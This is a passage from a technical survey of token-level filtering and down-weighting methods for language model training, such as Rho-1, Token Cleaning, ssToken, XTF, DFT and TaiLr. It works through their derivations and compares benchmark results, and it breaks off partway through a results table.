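If the cutoff in this batch is 0.5, Rho-1 trains only on the learnable step. Loss truncation with a cutoff of 2.5 would drop that step and keep the known word. Rho-1 therefore keeps tokens with a high loss if the scoring model's loss on them is low. But like loss truncation, it does not distinguish the typo from the name.

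Now suppose that the curated text contains the name, while the web page and the main model stay the same. The name's scoring loss falls from 6.8 to 2.0, and its excess loss rises to 5.0, the highest of the four, so the method keeps it. The method would also keep a typo that was common in the curated text. The curated text therefore determines which improbable tokens count as useful, and the method doesn't check whether any of them are correct.

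### The origin in RHO-LOSS

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, had introduced the same subtraction for whole examples, mostly labeled images. They wanted to choose the example $(x, y)$ that would most improve a model's predictions on a holdout set, which is data set aside from training. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too slow, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. If $D$ is the data the model has already trained on and $D_{\text{ho}}$ is the holdout set, with inputs $x_{\text{ho}}$ and labels $y_{\text{ho}}$, then

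$$\log \frac{p(y_{\text{ho}} \mid x_{\text{ho}};\, D, (x,y))}{p(y_{\text{ho}} \mid x_{\text{ho}};\, D)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x;\, D, D_{\text{ho}})}{p(y \mid x;\, D)}$$

The left side is how much the example helps predict the holdout set. The right side is how much the holdout set helps predict the example, which is the example's loss under a model trained on $D$ minus its loss under a model trained on both $D$ and the holdout set. The method, RHO-LOSS, approximates the second loss with a small model trained on the holdout set alone. The approximations are fairly rough. In a test on handwritten digits, the final ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the most faithful version.

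RHO-LOSS worked well on data with wrong labels. Mindermann and colleagues assigned random labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Training on the highest-loss images reached 28% accuracy because it concentrated on the wrong labels. Ordinary training reached 85% and RHO-LOSS 91%. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS needed two passes through the data to match the best result from 50 passes of ordinary training.

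RHO-LOSS also gives rare content a low score, by design. A holdout set contains few examples that resemble an unusual one, so the scoring model has a high loss on the unusual example. In a test on a dataset where 20% of the classes supplied 80% of the images, RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection would, although their labels were correct. This makes sense if the goal is a low average loss on similar data, where the rare classes seldom appear. But the RHO-LOSS paper warns in its ethics statement that the method could neglect data about minority groups, and suggests that a more balanced holdout set might prevent this.

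Rho-1 replaces the random holdout set with curated text. By the same derivation, a high excess loss marks the tokens that would help a model predict the curated text. This is a reasonable aim if the curated text resembles what the model will have to write, but it differs from removing errors.

### What the loss trajectories show

Lin and colleagues motivated their method by tracking the loss on individual tokens during ordinary training. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a line to each token's losses and counted a change of more than 0.2 as a rise or fall. They labeled the remaining tokens "low" or "high" depending on whether their final loss was below or above average.

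| Trajectory | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stays low | 51% |
| Falls | 26% |
| Rises | 12% |
| Stays high | 11% |

They attribute the persistently high losses to inherently unpredictable text, and describe many of the tokens that fail to converge as noisy. Their evidence is that most tokens with strongly fluctuating losses came from messy passages with custom symbols, gibberish, timetables or bibliographic references. This doesn't show that the 11% are noise, because the fluctuating tokens came from several of the groups, including tokens whose loss stayed low, and they don't report how many were errors. Timetables and references are also usually correct, even when they are hard to predict.

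Using validation text adds to the problem. If a name or date appears on only one validation page, training on other pages can't make it much more predictable, so its loss will stay high whether it is right or wrong.

The shares also suggest that most of the tokens Rho-1 drops do not have persistently high losses. It drops 40 of every 100 tokens with the smaller model, and if the same shares hold in the training text, at most 11 of those 40 can have persistently high losses. The model presumably already predicts many of the others well.

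Much of what Rho-1's token selection drops is probably irrelevant rather than false. Lin and colleagues reproduce one OpenWebMath page where join dates, follower counts and advertisements for test preparation surround a forum thread about an algebra problem. Another page discusses sulphuric acid in Australia. They found that most of the tokens Rho-1 selected were closely related to mathematics, so the selection works at least partly as a topic filter.

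### Results in mathematics and general text

The main experiments compared Rho-1 with models trained on all of the same 15 billion tokens. The table includes results on GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) and the average over nine mathematical benchmarks. For the last column, both versions of each model received the same further fine-tuning on 69,000 solutions that use computer code.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | Nine-task average | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
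|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | All tokens | 6.4 | 21.6 | 51.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Rho-1 | 29.8 | 38.1 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | All tokens | 42.9 | 55.8 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Rho-1 | 66.9 | 66.2 | 81.3 |

These were large gains in 2024. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so the scores are now useful only for comparing the methods.

In a general-domain experiment, TinyLlama trained on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The scoring model had trained on 1.9 billion tokens from open instruction datasets. Rho-1 scored an average of 6.8 points higher across 15 benchmarks than a model trained the ordinary way, with gains of more than 10 points in code and mathematics.

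### How much of the gain comes from the curated text?

Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to not wasting training on noisy or already learned tokens. Another explanation is that the selection passes on information from the curated text. The main model never trains on that text, but it does train on the web tokens that the text made easier to predict.

The mathematical scoring model was trained for three passes on 0.5 billion curated tokens, some of them written by GPT models. One source was MetaMath, a dataset of questions rewritten from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and GSM8K and MATH are also among the nine benchmarks. The simplest test for transfer from the curated text would be to train a model on that text plus the web pages, without selection. The reported results include neither this baseline nor the scoring model's own benchmark scores, so the size of the transfer has to be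 estimated indirectly.

The best evidence of how much the curated text matters is an experiment without it. Lin and colleagues trained the scoring model on OpenWebMath itself and used it to select tokens from the same corpus. They kept tokens on which the scoring model had a low loss, a low entropy, or both, instead of using excess loss. The best version raised the average over six benchmarks from 21.5 to 24.8, a gain of 3.3 points. Rho-1 with curated text gained 22.6 points on the same benchmarks. The gain without curated text was therefore about 15% as large, and that may be a slight overestimate, since 24.8 was the best of 21 settings. The selection rule also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the curated text, but it suggests that most of the improvement depended on it.

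This experiment also tests something close to loss truncation on a large scale, because one version simply drops the tokens on which the scoring model has the highest loss:

| Share of tokens kept | Six-task average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.5 |
| 90% | 23.4 |
| 80% | 23.4 |
| 70% | 23.9 |
| 60% | 23.0 |
| 50% | 20.7 |

Dropping up to 40% of the tokens helped slightly, but dropping half hurt slightly. Unlike in loss truncation, the scoring model is fixed, so the selection doesn't change as the main model learns.

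Several other results fit the transfer explanation. Rho-1's lead on GSM8K shrank from 23.4 points to 8.0 for TinyLlama, and from 24.0 to 3.8 for Mistral, once both versions had trained on the same worked solutions. This would be expected if selection had mainly taught the model something that worked solutions also teach, such as how to set out an answer. TinyLlama also gained 32.1 points on MAWPS, another set of word problems, but only 1.7 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Lin and colleagues show that selection lowers the "downstream loss", but they measure that loss on MetaMath, which is part of the curated text.

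The choice of scoring model matters too. When TinyLlama scored the tokens for Llama-2-7B, the average rose only from 43.5 to 44.4. This may be because the difference in loss between two unlike models depends largely on their size and earlier training.

Rho-1 also made the model worse at predicting the tokens it left out. Loss on those tokens rose significantly during training, as the model converged on the kind of text the scoring model favored. Lin and colleagues report no harmful effects, but they mainly tested skills that the curated text covers. A test of rare facts from the dropped parts of the corpus would be more informative.

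*Rho-1* tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on fewer than 100 billion tokens, and suggests that very large models might learn to focus on useful content without token selection. In a later pretraining comparison, *ESLM* (2025) found that Rho-1 needed 12% more compute than ordinary training, while random token selection needed 298% more. *ESLM*'s own method, which concentrates on tokens with high risk scores, needed 16% less than ordinary training.

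### Token Cleaning

Later methods apply the same idea to fine-tuning. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, treat every token as having a hidden label: 1 if it is worth training on and 0 if it is uninformative or harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning in effect labels every token in the reference text 1. If $\eta$ is the share of labels that are wrong and $M$ is the number of tokens, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model's error is at most

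$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}$$

Cleaning lowers $\eta$ if it labels tokens more accurately, but it also leaves fewer tokens. If it keeps a share $r$ of them, the bound improves when

$$\eta_{\text{full}} - \eta_{\text{clean}} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt r} - 1\right)$$

With ten million tokens, $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is about 0.0003. Cleaning therefore only has to correct a further 0.03% of the labels, and the loss of data hardly matters. The result depends almost entirely on how accurate the labels are, which nobody can measure because the true labels are unknown. Wrongly dropping an informative token counts as an error in $\eta$, but the theorem cannot be used to find how often this happens.

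In practice, Pang and colleagues score each token by the loss of the base model minus the loss of a scoring model, and keep the top 60%. The scoring model is the base model after fine-tuning on 10,000 of the 50,000 examples. The method has two versions:

- Fixed-model cleaning scores all the data once and then fine-tunes the base model on the selected tokens. It ranks tokens across the whole dataset, so a poor example can lose all its tokens. The comparison version of Rho-1 instead drops the same share from every example.
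- Self-evolving cleaning splits the data into five parts. It trains on every token of one part, uses the resulting model to select tokens from the next, trains on those, and repeats.

The choice of scoring model strongly affects the outcome, and the trained model can pick up the scoring model's weaknesses without gaining its knowledge. Pang and colleagues replaced the original scoring model with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is larger and generally more capable. With fixed-model cleaning, the trained model's score on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages, fell from 52.6 to 39.2, below the 49.6 from training on all the tokens. The larger scoring model was itself poor at TyDiQA, scoring 21.6 compared with 41.2 for the original. It was much better at MMLU (68.2 compared with 56.9), but using it to select tokens did not raise the trained model's MMLU score.

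### ssToken

Training a scoring model takes time and needs suitable text. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an earlier version of the same model, such as the base model before fine-tuning. It reverses the subtraction, taking the earlier model's loss minus the current model's, so the tokens whose loss has fallen most during training score highest.

In the four-token example, suppose the loss on the learnable step has fallen from 3.0 to 2.0 while the loss on the rare name is still 7.0. The step scores 1.0 and the name scores 0. A token's score rises only after the token becomes easier to predict, which puts a fact that appears only once at a disadvantage. The two models are also identical at the start, so early selection by this score is nearly random.

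Qin and colleagues therefore add a second score based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on information from other tokens. For each response token, they add up its attention to the prompt tokens, and they weight this score equally with the change in loss. They argue that some tokens remain hard to predict but still matter to the answer. The attention score might keep a rare name that appears in the prompt, but it's less likely to keep a correct fact that isn't in the prompt. Selecting tokens by either score alone worked better than training on all tokens, and combining the scores usually worked better still.

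### Results in fine-tuning

The table gives average scores, with the seven-benchmark rows taken from Pang and colleagues and the ten-benchmark rows from Qin and colleagues. The Token Cleaning scores are for the better of its two versions. The selection methods kept 60% of the tokens, except with Qwen-2.5-14B, where they kept 80%.

| Model | Benchmarks | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
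|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7 | 49.87 | 49.43 | 51.46 | 53.00 | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 56.70 | 56.57 | 58.55 | 59.20 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 54.12 | 53.64 | 53.60 | 55.20 | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10 | 50.35 | 49.82 | 51.65 | 51.87 | 52.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 | 57.49 | 57.42 | 59.01 | 59.14 | 59.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10 | 59.73 | 58.72 | 58.49 | 58.83 | 60.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10 | 64.50 | 64.62 | 64.80 | 64.87 | 65.84 |

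The gains are much smaller than in the original Rho-1 experiments. Rho-1 scored below ordinary fine-tuning on Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and Token Cleaning also scored below it on Qwen-2.5-7B. In each study the newly proposed method scored highest, which is common when researchers tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Dropping 40% of the tokens at random lowered scores by at most about one point, which suggests that many tokens in these datasets are redundant for the skills tested.

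Much of the improvement also comes from one benchmark, TyDiQA. In the ten-benchmark comparison, Rho-1's lead over ordinary training on LLaMA-3.2-3B is 1.3 points, but it falls to 0.2 without TyDiQA. On Qwen-2.5-14B, excluding TyDiQA turns Rho-1's 0.3-point lead into a 0.4-point deficit. ssToken keeps about half of its 2.2-point lead on LLaMA-3.2-3B. The base models score only 19 to 29 on TyDiQA and improve greatly with any fine-tuning, so part of this gain may reflect the form of the answers more than what the models know.

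Tests of factual knowledge improved little, if at all. During self-evolving cleaning of LLaMA-3.2-3B, the MMLU score fell every round, from 57.3 to 56.2, while scores on TyDiQA and two other benchmarks rose or held steady. Pang and colleagues describe this as "the poor get poorer". A scoring model that is weak in some area selects the wrong tokens there, and training on them makes the next scoring model weaker still. The drop is small and comes from one training run, but it is what we would expect if selection were removing some correct facts.

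A more recent comparison is less favorable. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) tested these methods on Gemma-3-4B:

| Training | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.4 | 59.7 | 44.3 |
| All tokens | 55.7 | 59.6 | 43.0 |
| Random selection | 54.4 | 58.9 | 40.3 |
| Rho-1 | 53.9 | 57.7 | 36.9 |
| Token Cleaning | 53.4 | 57.6 | 35.9 |
| ssToken | 53.6 | 59.3 | 42.4 |

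Rho-1 and Token Cleaning did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K they scored six to seven points lower than training on all tokens, a gap far larger than the reported variation between runs. ssToken's scores were closer to those from training on all tokens but did not beat them on any benchmark.

Qin and colleagues point out that none of these methods speeds up fine-tuning, because the model still has to process the masked tokens as context. A separate scoring model takes additional compute.

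### XTF

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, object that methods like Rho-1 assume that the curated text is free of noise, which nobody has shown. Their own method, XTF, does without a scoring model. It masks a token if it fails any one of three tests:

- Reasoning importance: the base model gives the token unusually little attention.
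- Knowledge novelty: the base model already gives the token a probability above 95%.
- Task relevance: the token's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning without context, falls in a group far from the average for the dataset.

The novelty test does the reverse of loss truncation by dropping tokens with a loss *below* 0.05. No test drops a token for having a high loss. The typo and the rare name in the earlier example both pass the novelty test, although the relevance test could still remove a rare name.

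Yang and colleagues compared the methods on ten combinations of model and fine-tuning technique. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 37.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 40.5% with Rho-1, 41.0% with Token Cleaning and 45.7% with XTF. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the averages were 30.4%, 33.5%, 33.7% and 37.1%, in the same order. Dropping whole examples averaged 41.4% on GSM8K, slightly better than Rho-1.

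However, the baselines look weak. Mistral-7B scored only 15.0% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights. Lin and colleagues measured 41.2% for the base model without any fine-tuning, though they put a few worked examples in the prompt. If ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse, part of XTF's gain may come from reducing that harm.

Of the three filters tested alone, the novelty filter, which masks highly probable tokens, helped most. It raised the average over six model and task combinations from 30.7% to 34.5%. The attention filter reached 32.0% and the relevance filter 33.3%, while all three together reached 40.1%. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for gains of this kind in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, a position paper that places Rho-1, Token Cleaning and ssToken in one family. They argue that easy tokens take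 up most of the gradient and outweigh the rare tokens that matter. But a token with a probability above 95% has a gradient of less than 0.05 on its own logit, so easy tokens could dominate only if they were extremely numerous. The reason for the gain is therefore unclear. Since the novelty filter removes only text that the model already expects, a higher benchmark score after token selection is not evidence that the selection removed errors.

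## Down-weighting tokens the model finds improbable

Truncation and masking give every token a weight of one or zero. A softer approach keeps all tokens in the loss but gives lower weights to tokens with lower probability under the model. Researchers have proposed several such losses for different reasons, and most are versions of one formula.

### One family of losses

With the ordinary log loss, the gradient on the reference token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token. The softer losses multiply this by a power of $p$:

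$$p^{\alpha}(1-p)$$

Ordinary training has $\alpha = 0$. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, write the corresponding loss as

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which approaches $-\log p$ as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and equals $1-p$ at $\alpha = 1$. Training with $\alpha = 1$ therefore raises the average probability of the reference tokens instead of their average log probability.

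The change reduces the gradient most for improbable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a gradient of 0.99 under the log loss, 0.099 with $\alpha = ½$ and 0.0099 with $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.99 has the same gradient.

### Where each loss leads

Let $r_i$ be the shares of the three answers in the A/B/C example: 60%, 30% and 10%. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot lower the average loss, so $r_i\,p_i^{\alpha-1}$ must be equal for all the answers. For $\alpha$ below 1, this gives

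$$p_i \propto r_i^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = ½$, each answer's probability is its squared share (0.36, 0.09 or 0.01) divided by the sum of the squares. With $\alpha = 1$, the average loss is $1 - (0.6\,p_A + 0.3\,p_B + 0.1\,p_C)$, which is lowest when the model always answers A. The last row of the table uses a hard cutoff, where after ordinary training the model trains only on tokens to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.2.

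| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss ($\alpha = 0$) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\alpha = ½$ | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cutoff at $p = 0.2$ | 67% | 33% | 0% |

As with the log loss, none of these results depends on whether C is correct. The losses also don't favor correct answers among the common ones. If A is a mistake that most writers make, setting $\alpha = 1$ still raises its share from 60% to 100%.

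The formula has the same form as temperature sampling, which gives probabilities proportional to $r_i^{1/T}$ when applied to an ordinarily trained model. When a model can fit its data, training with $\alpha = 1/2$ therefore has the same result as ordinary training followed by sampling at temperature 0.5, and $\alpha = 1$ has the same result as greedy decoding. Any further benefit must come from how the model handles data it cannot fit, or from how training on one input affects its outputs on others.

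The effect of the cutoff depends on where training starts. Suppose a pretrained model initially gives A a probability of 0.1, B 0.3 and C 0.6. A is the most common reference, but its probability is below the cutoff of 0.2, so the model never trains on it and ends up answering B 75% of the time and C 25%. In a real dataset, training on other inputs might raise A above the cutoff, but the examples of A can't do so because they are excluded. With $\alpha = 1$, the model would eventually settle on A, though slowly, because A's gradient starts at 0.09 instead of 0.9. With $\alpha$ above 1, the final answer can also depend on the initial probabilities.

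### GOLD

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, derived the weight $p$ from reinforcement learning. They wanted to optimize the quality of the model's own outputs but had only human texts to learn from. A standard correction for this mismatch multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability under the model divided by its probability under the process that produced the data. The second probability is unknown, so Pang and He treated it as constant, which leaves $p$.

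Their method, GOLD, also multiplies the gradient by an estimate of quality. In the simplest version, this estimate is the same for every reference. The other two versions use the probabilities that an ordinarily trained model assigns to the token and the next five tokens to estimate how likely a person would be to write them. Pang and He introduce this estimate because a reference can be an uncommon output with rare words. In these two versions, a rare but correct reference therefore loses weight twice, once through $p$ and once through the quality estimate.

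With transformer models, Pang and He set a floor of 0.1 to 0.2 on GOLD's weight $p$, depending on the task. With a floor of 0.1 and equal quality estimates, the A/B/C example ends at about 93% A, 5% B and 2% C instead of 100% A, because any answer with a probability below the floor gets one tenth of the ordinary gradient.

On XSum, GOLD raised BART's ROUGE-2 score from 22.1 to 22.6. Crowd workers preferred its summaries in 35.0% of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 21.5%, with the rest tied. But the workers judged which summary was closer in meaning to the reference, without seeing the article, so a summary could win by repeating a detail from the reference that the article didn't support. Pang and He acknowledge that the model tends to ignore difficult references, and suggest that these may sometimes be noise or outliers.

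### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use $\alpha = 1$ without a floor or a quality estimate. Their argument for Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) starts from the derivative of the logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

They interpret ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning in which the model receives a reward of 1 for producing the reference, multiplied by $1/p$. They argue that this factor, which is huge when the reference is improbable, makes training unstable and causes overfitting. Multiplying the loss by $p$, treated as a constant when computing the gradient, cancels the factor.

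The factor $1/p$ helps preserve rare answers, however. In the A/B/C example, C appears in only one reference in ten, but it keeps its share of the probability because each appearance counts for more. Without the factor, the most common answer gains probability at the expense of the others. The reinforcement learning view doesn't help identify errors either, because the reward is 1 for matching the reference even if the reference is wrong.

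The argument is about whole texts, but in practice DFT has to weight each token separately. A 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about two in ten billion, and weighting by that number would effectively stop training.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked math solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.25 on five benchmarks before fine-tuning, 23.62 after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.15 after DFT. They point out that DFT reverses the logic of focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by a power of $1-p$ to give hard examples relatively more weight. In their view, underfitting was once the main problem, but memorization is now the greater one. Shen and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that more trivial tokens should get less weight so that rare but critical tokens get enough training.

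### TaiLr

TaiLr, which Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, derived from the same distance that motivated loss truncation, has an adjustable weight:

$$\frac{p}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,p}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the weight is 1 for every token, as in ordinary training. At $\gamma = 1$ it is $p$, as in DFT. When $\gamma$ is small, a token with probability $\gamma$ gets a weight of about one half.

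Between these ends, TaiLr behaves more like a cutoff than a power of $p$ does. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the A/B/C example ends at 69% A, 29% B and 2% C. Once $\gamma$ reaches 0.125, C disappears completely, while A and B still share the probability. TaiLr thus removes rare answers before it does much to common ones. (Ji and colleagues also put a floor under the weight, to protect the early stage of training, when a model's predictions are close to random. This would keep C from disappearing.)

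TaiLr does this because it only approximates the total variation distance, which is zero when the model matches the references at 60/30/10. The true gradient compares the model's probability for a text with the text's probability in the data, and is zero if the model's is already high enough. The data probability is unknown, so at $\gamma = 1$ TaiLr treats each reference as the only possible answer. Ji and colleagues prove that the average distance to these single answers is an upper bound on the true distance. But the bound is 0.54 for a model that matches the references and 0.40 for one that always answers A, so minimizing it moves a matching model from a true distance of 0 to one of 0.4.

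A smaller $\gamma$ reduces this problem, but the best value depended heavily on the task. It was about 0.1 for translating German into English and about 0.00001 for writing stories, where quality fell quickly as $\gamma$ approached 1. At 0.00001, a token with a probability of 0.05 keeps 99.98% of its weight, so the best loss for stories was almost the same as the ordinary loss. This makes sense because a good story can continue in many ways, most of them improbable.

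TaiLr's gains on the other tasks were modest. In translation, it scored 35.05 BLEU, compared with 34.27 for ordinary training, 34.48 for loss truncation and 34.68 for GOLD. On Gigaword headlines, where unsupported facts are common, it scored 36.24 ROUGE-L, compared with 35.70 for ordinary training and 35.85 for loss truncation.

### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

Li and colleagues tested when these losses help. They fine-tuned pretrained models on about 67,000 worked math solutions from NuminaMath, the collection Wu and colleagues also used. The table gives average scores on five math benchmarks.

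| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Cutoff at $p = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The cutoff did about as well as $\alpha = 1$, so most of the gain seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens rather than from the shape of the weighting function. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose as $\alpha$ increased to about 1, then stayed roughly level up to 10.

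On other tasks the advantage shrank or reversed. The medical score is an average over ten tests, and in the puzzles the model reads text in large letters drawn with keyboard characters. The comparison on these tasks included only the log loss and $\alpha = 1$.

| Task | Model | Log loss | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medical questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.23 | 45.89 |
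| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Seven low-resource languages | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven low-resource languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Letter puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The puzzles are the clearest case of down-weighting suppressing correct content. A program generated them, so the answers are right, but the models' earlier training had included hardly anything similar. With $\alpha = 1$, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of them, and a measure of how closely its answers resembled the right ones fell from 44.9 before training to 10.2 afterwards. Training with the log loss raised it to 82.5. The low-resource languages, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Nepali, are a more practical example. Their training text is improbable mainly because the models have had little exposure to these languages.

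Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how much a model already knows about a task, which they measure as the average probability it gives the reference tokens before fine-tuning. This average was 0.76 to 0.81 for math, 0.50 to 0.59 for medicine and 0.01 to 0.07 for the puzzles. They recommend $\alpha = 1$ or a cutoff when the average is high and the log loss when it is low. The cutoff would very likely fail on the puzzles as well. If the average probability is 0.01, at most 5% of the tokens can reach 0.2, so the cutoff would remove nearly all of the training signal.

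The measure is easy to compute but a doubtful guide to what a model can do. By this measure, LLaMA-3.1-8B is strong in math, although it averaged less than 1% on the benchmarks before fine-tuning. Much of a worked solution is copied expressions and routine algebra, which a model can predict without being able to solve the problem. Li and colleagues concede that predicted probability does not always match capability.

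They also compared models of different sizes on general instructions. Responses from models trained with $\alpha = 1$ beat those from models trained with the log loss in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This fits their account, but the learning rate also fell from 0.00005 for the smallest model to 0.000001 for the largest, so size may not be the only cause.

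### What the theory assumes

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about how fast two losses, $1-p$ and the log loss, raise the probability of the *true* token at the first instant of fine-tuning. This token may differ from the reference token. The theorem assumes that a strong model gives the true and reference tokens a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and that a weak model gives all tokens equal probability. Under some further simplifications, $1-p$ raises the true token's probability faster for the strong model, while the log loss does so for the weak one.

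A small example shows why. Suppose that a model gives the true token a probability of 0.8 and two wrong tokens 0.1 each. The change in the true token's probability after one small training step, in arbitrary units, is then:

| Reference token | Log loss | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True token | +0.048 | +0.038 |
| Wrong token | −0.192 | −0.019 |

The log loss helps more than $\alpha = 1$ when the reference is right, but does ten times as much harm when it is wrong. On average, $\alpha = 1$ does better once more than about 5% of the references are wrong. A weak model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.01 learns a hundredth as fast with $\alpha = 1$ as with the log loss, and the greater tolerance of errors is of little use.

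The result for strong models depends on errors in the references, because the formal version of the theorem requires a high enough rate of wrong labels. Without wrong labels, the log loss would perform better for strong models too, at least at the start of training. Since the theorem assumes that enough of the references are wrong, it cannot show that the improbable tokens in math solutions are wrong.

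Li and colleagues tested this further with known errors by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the original labels, accuracy was 95.0% with the log loss and 93.4% with $\alpha = 1$. After the researchers changed some labels, accuracy fell to 27.0% with the log loss but only to 91.6% with $\alpha = 1$. This is strong evidence that down-weighting can protect a capable model from wrong answers. The size of the drop with the log loss is surprising, because the researchers describe the changes as small, and a model that reproduced wrong labels only as often as it saw them would still favor the right answer on most questions. Something besides the share of errors must have mattered, such as how the model generalized from them.

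They also class the clean version of this test as "model weak" and the noisy version as "model strong", although both use the same model and questions. In effect, their scale combines how much the model knows with how reliable the references are.

### Were the improbable math tokens wrong?

Li and colleagues conclude that for strong models, low-probability tokens act mainly as noise. One of their tests suggests that the gains from down-weighting these tokens had another cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 10% of tokens to which it gave the highest probability, and this worked better than any larger selection. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 80.6% of the tokens a probability above 0.55. The best selection therefore left out about 70% of all tokens despite their being above that threshold, and it is hard to believe that most of those were errors.

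Sampling temperature may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Both Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues sampled math solutions at a temperature of 1.0, so improbable tokens appeared as often as the models' probabilities implied. If each of 100 steps in a solution has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, only about 37% of sampled solutions avoid such an error. Training with $\alpha = 1$ or a cutoff sharpens the model's predictions, much as a lower temperature would, and so prevents many of these errors. Greedy decoding after ordinary training might recover some of the same gain. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for the medical questions and the puzzles, where $\alpha = 1$ had no clear advantage, so temperature may account for some of the difference they found between tasks.

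Improbable tokens can also be an important part of a correct solution. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compared solutions with correct final answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on the same set of roughly 500,000 problems. The tokens with the highest losses were mostly words that connect steps or change direction, such as "Thus", "Wait" and "Perhaps". Before fine-tuning, the average loss on such words was 3.5 for one model's solutions and 4.1 for the other's. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.03 and 0.02, far below a cutoff of 0.2.

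The gpt-oss-120b solutions produced better models than the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, even though their training loss, around 0.6, was at least twice as high. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.6% on five math benchmarks after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions and 49.5% after training on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 50.5% and 29.5%.

A correct token can still be bad to learn. DeepSeek-R1's solutions often jump to a new idea without following up the last one, and the models trained on them learned to do the same. Removing the 10% of solutions with the highest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Another" raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 49.5% to 51.3%. Down-weighting improbable tokens could help for a similar reason, by making the model less likely to change direction. However, words that continue an argument, such as "Thus" and "yields", also had high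 losses.

### Tokens that contradict a confident model

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested DFT on math data in which every solution had a correct answer. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. The table shows average scores on three math benchmarks before the slash and three general benchmarks after it. EAFT is their own method.

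| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
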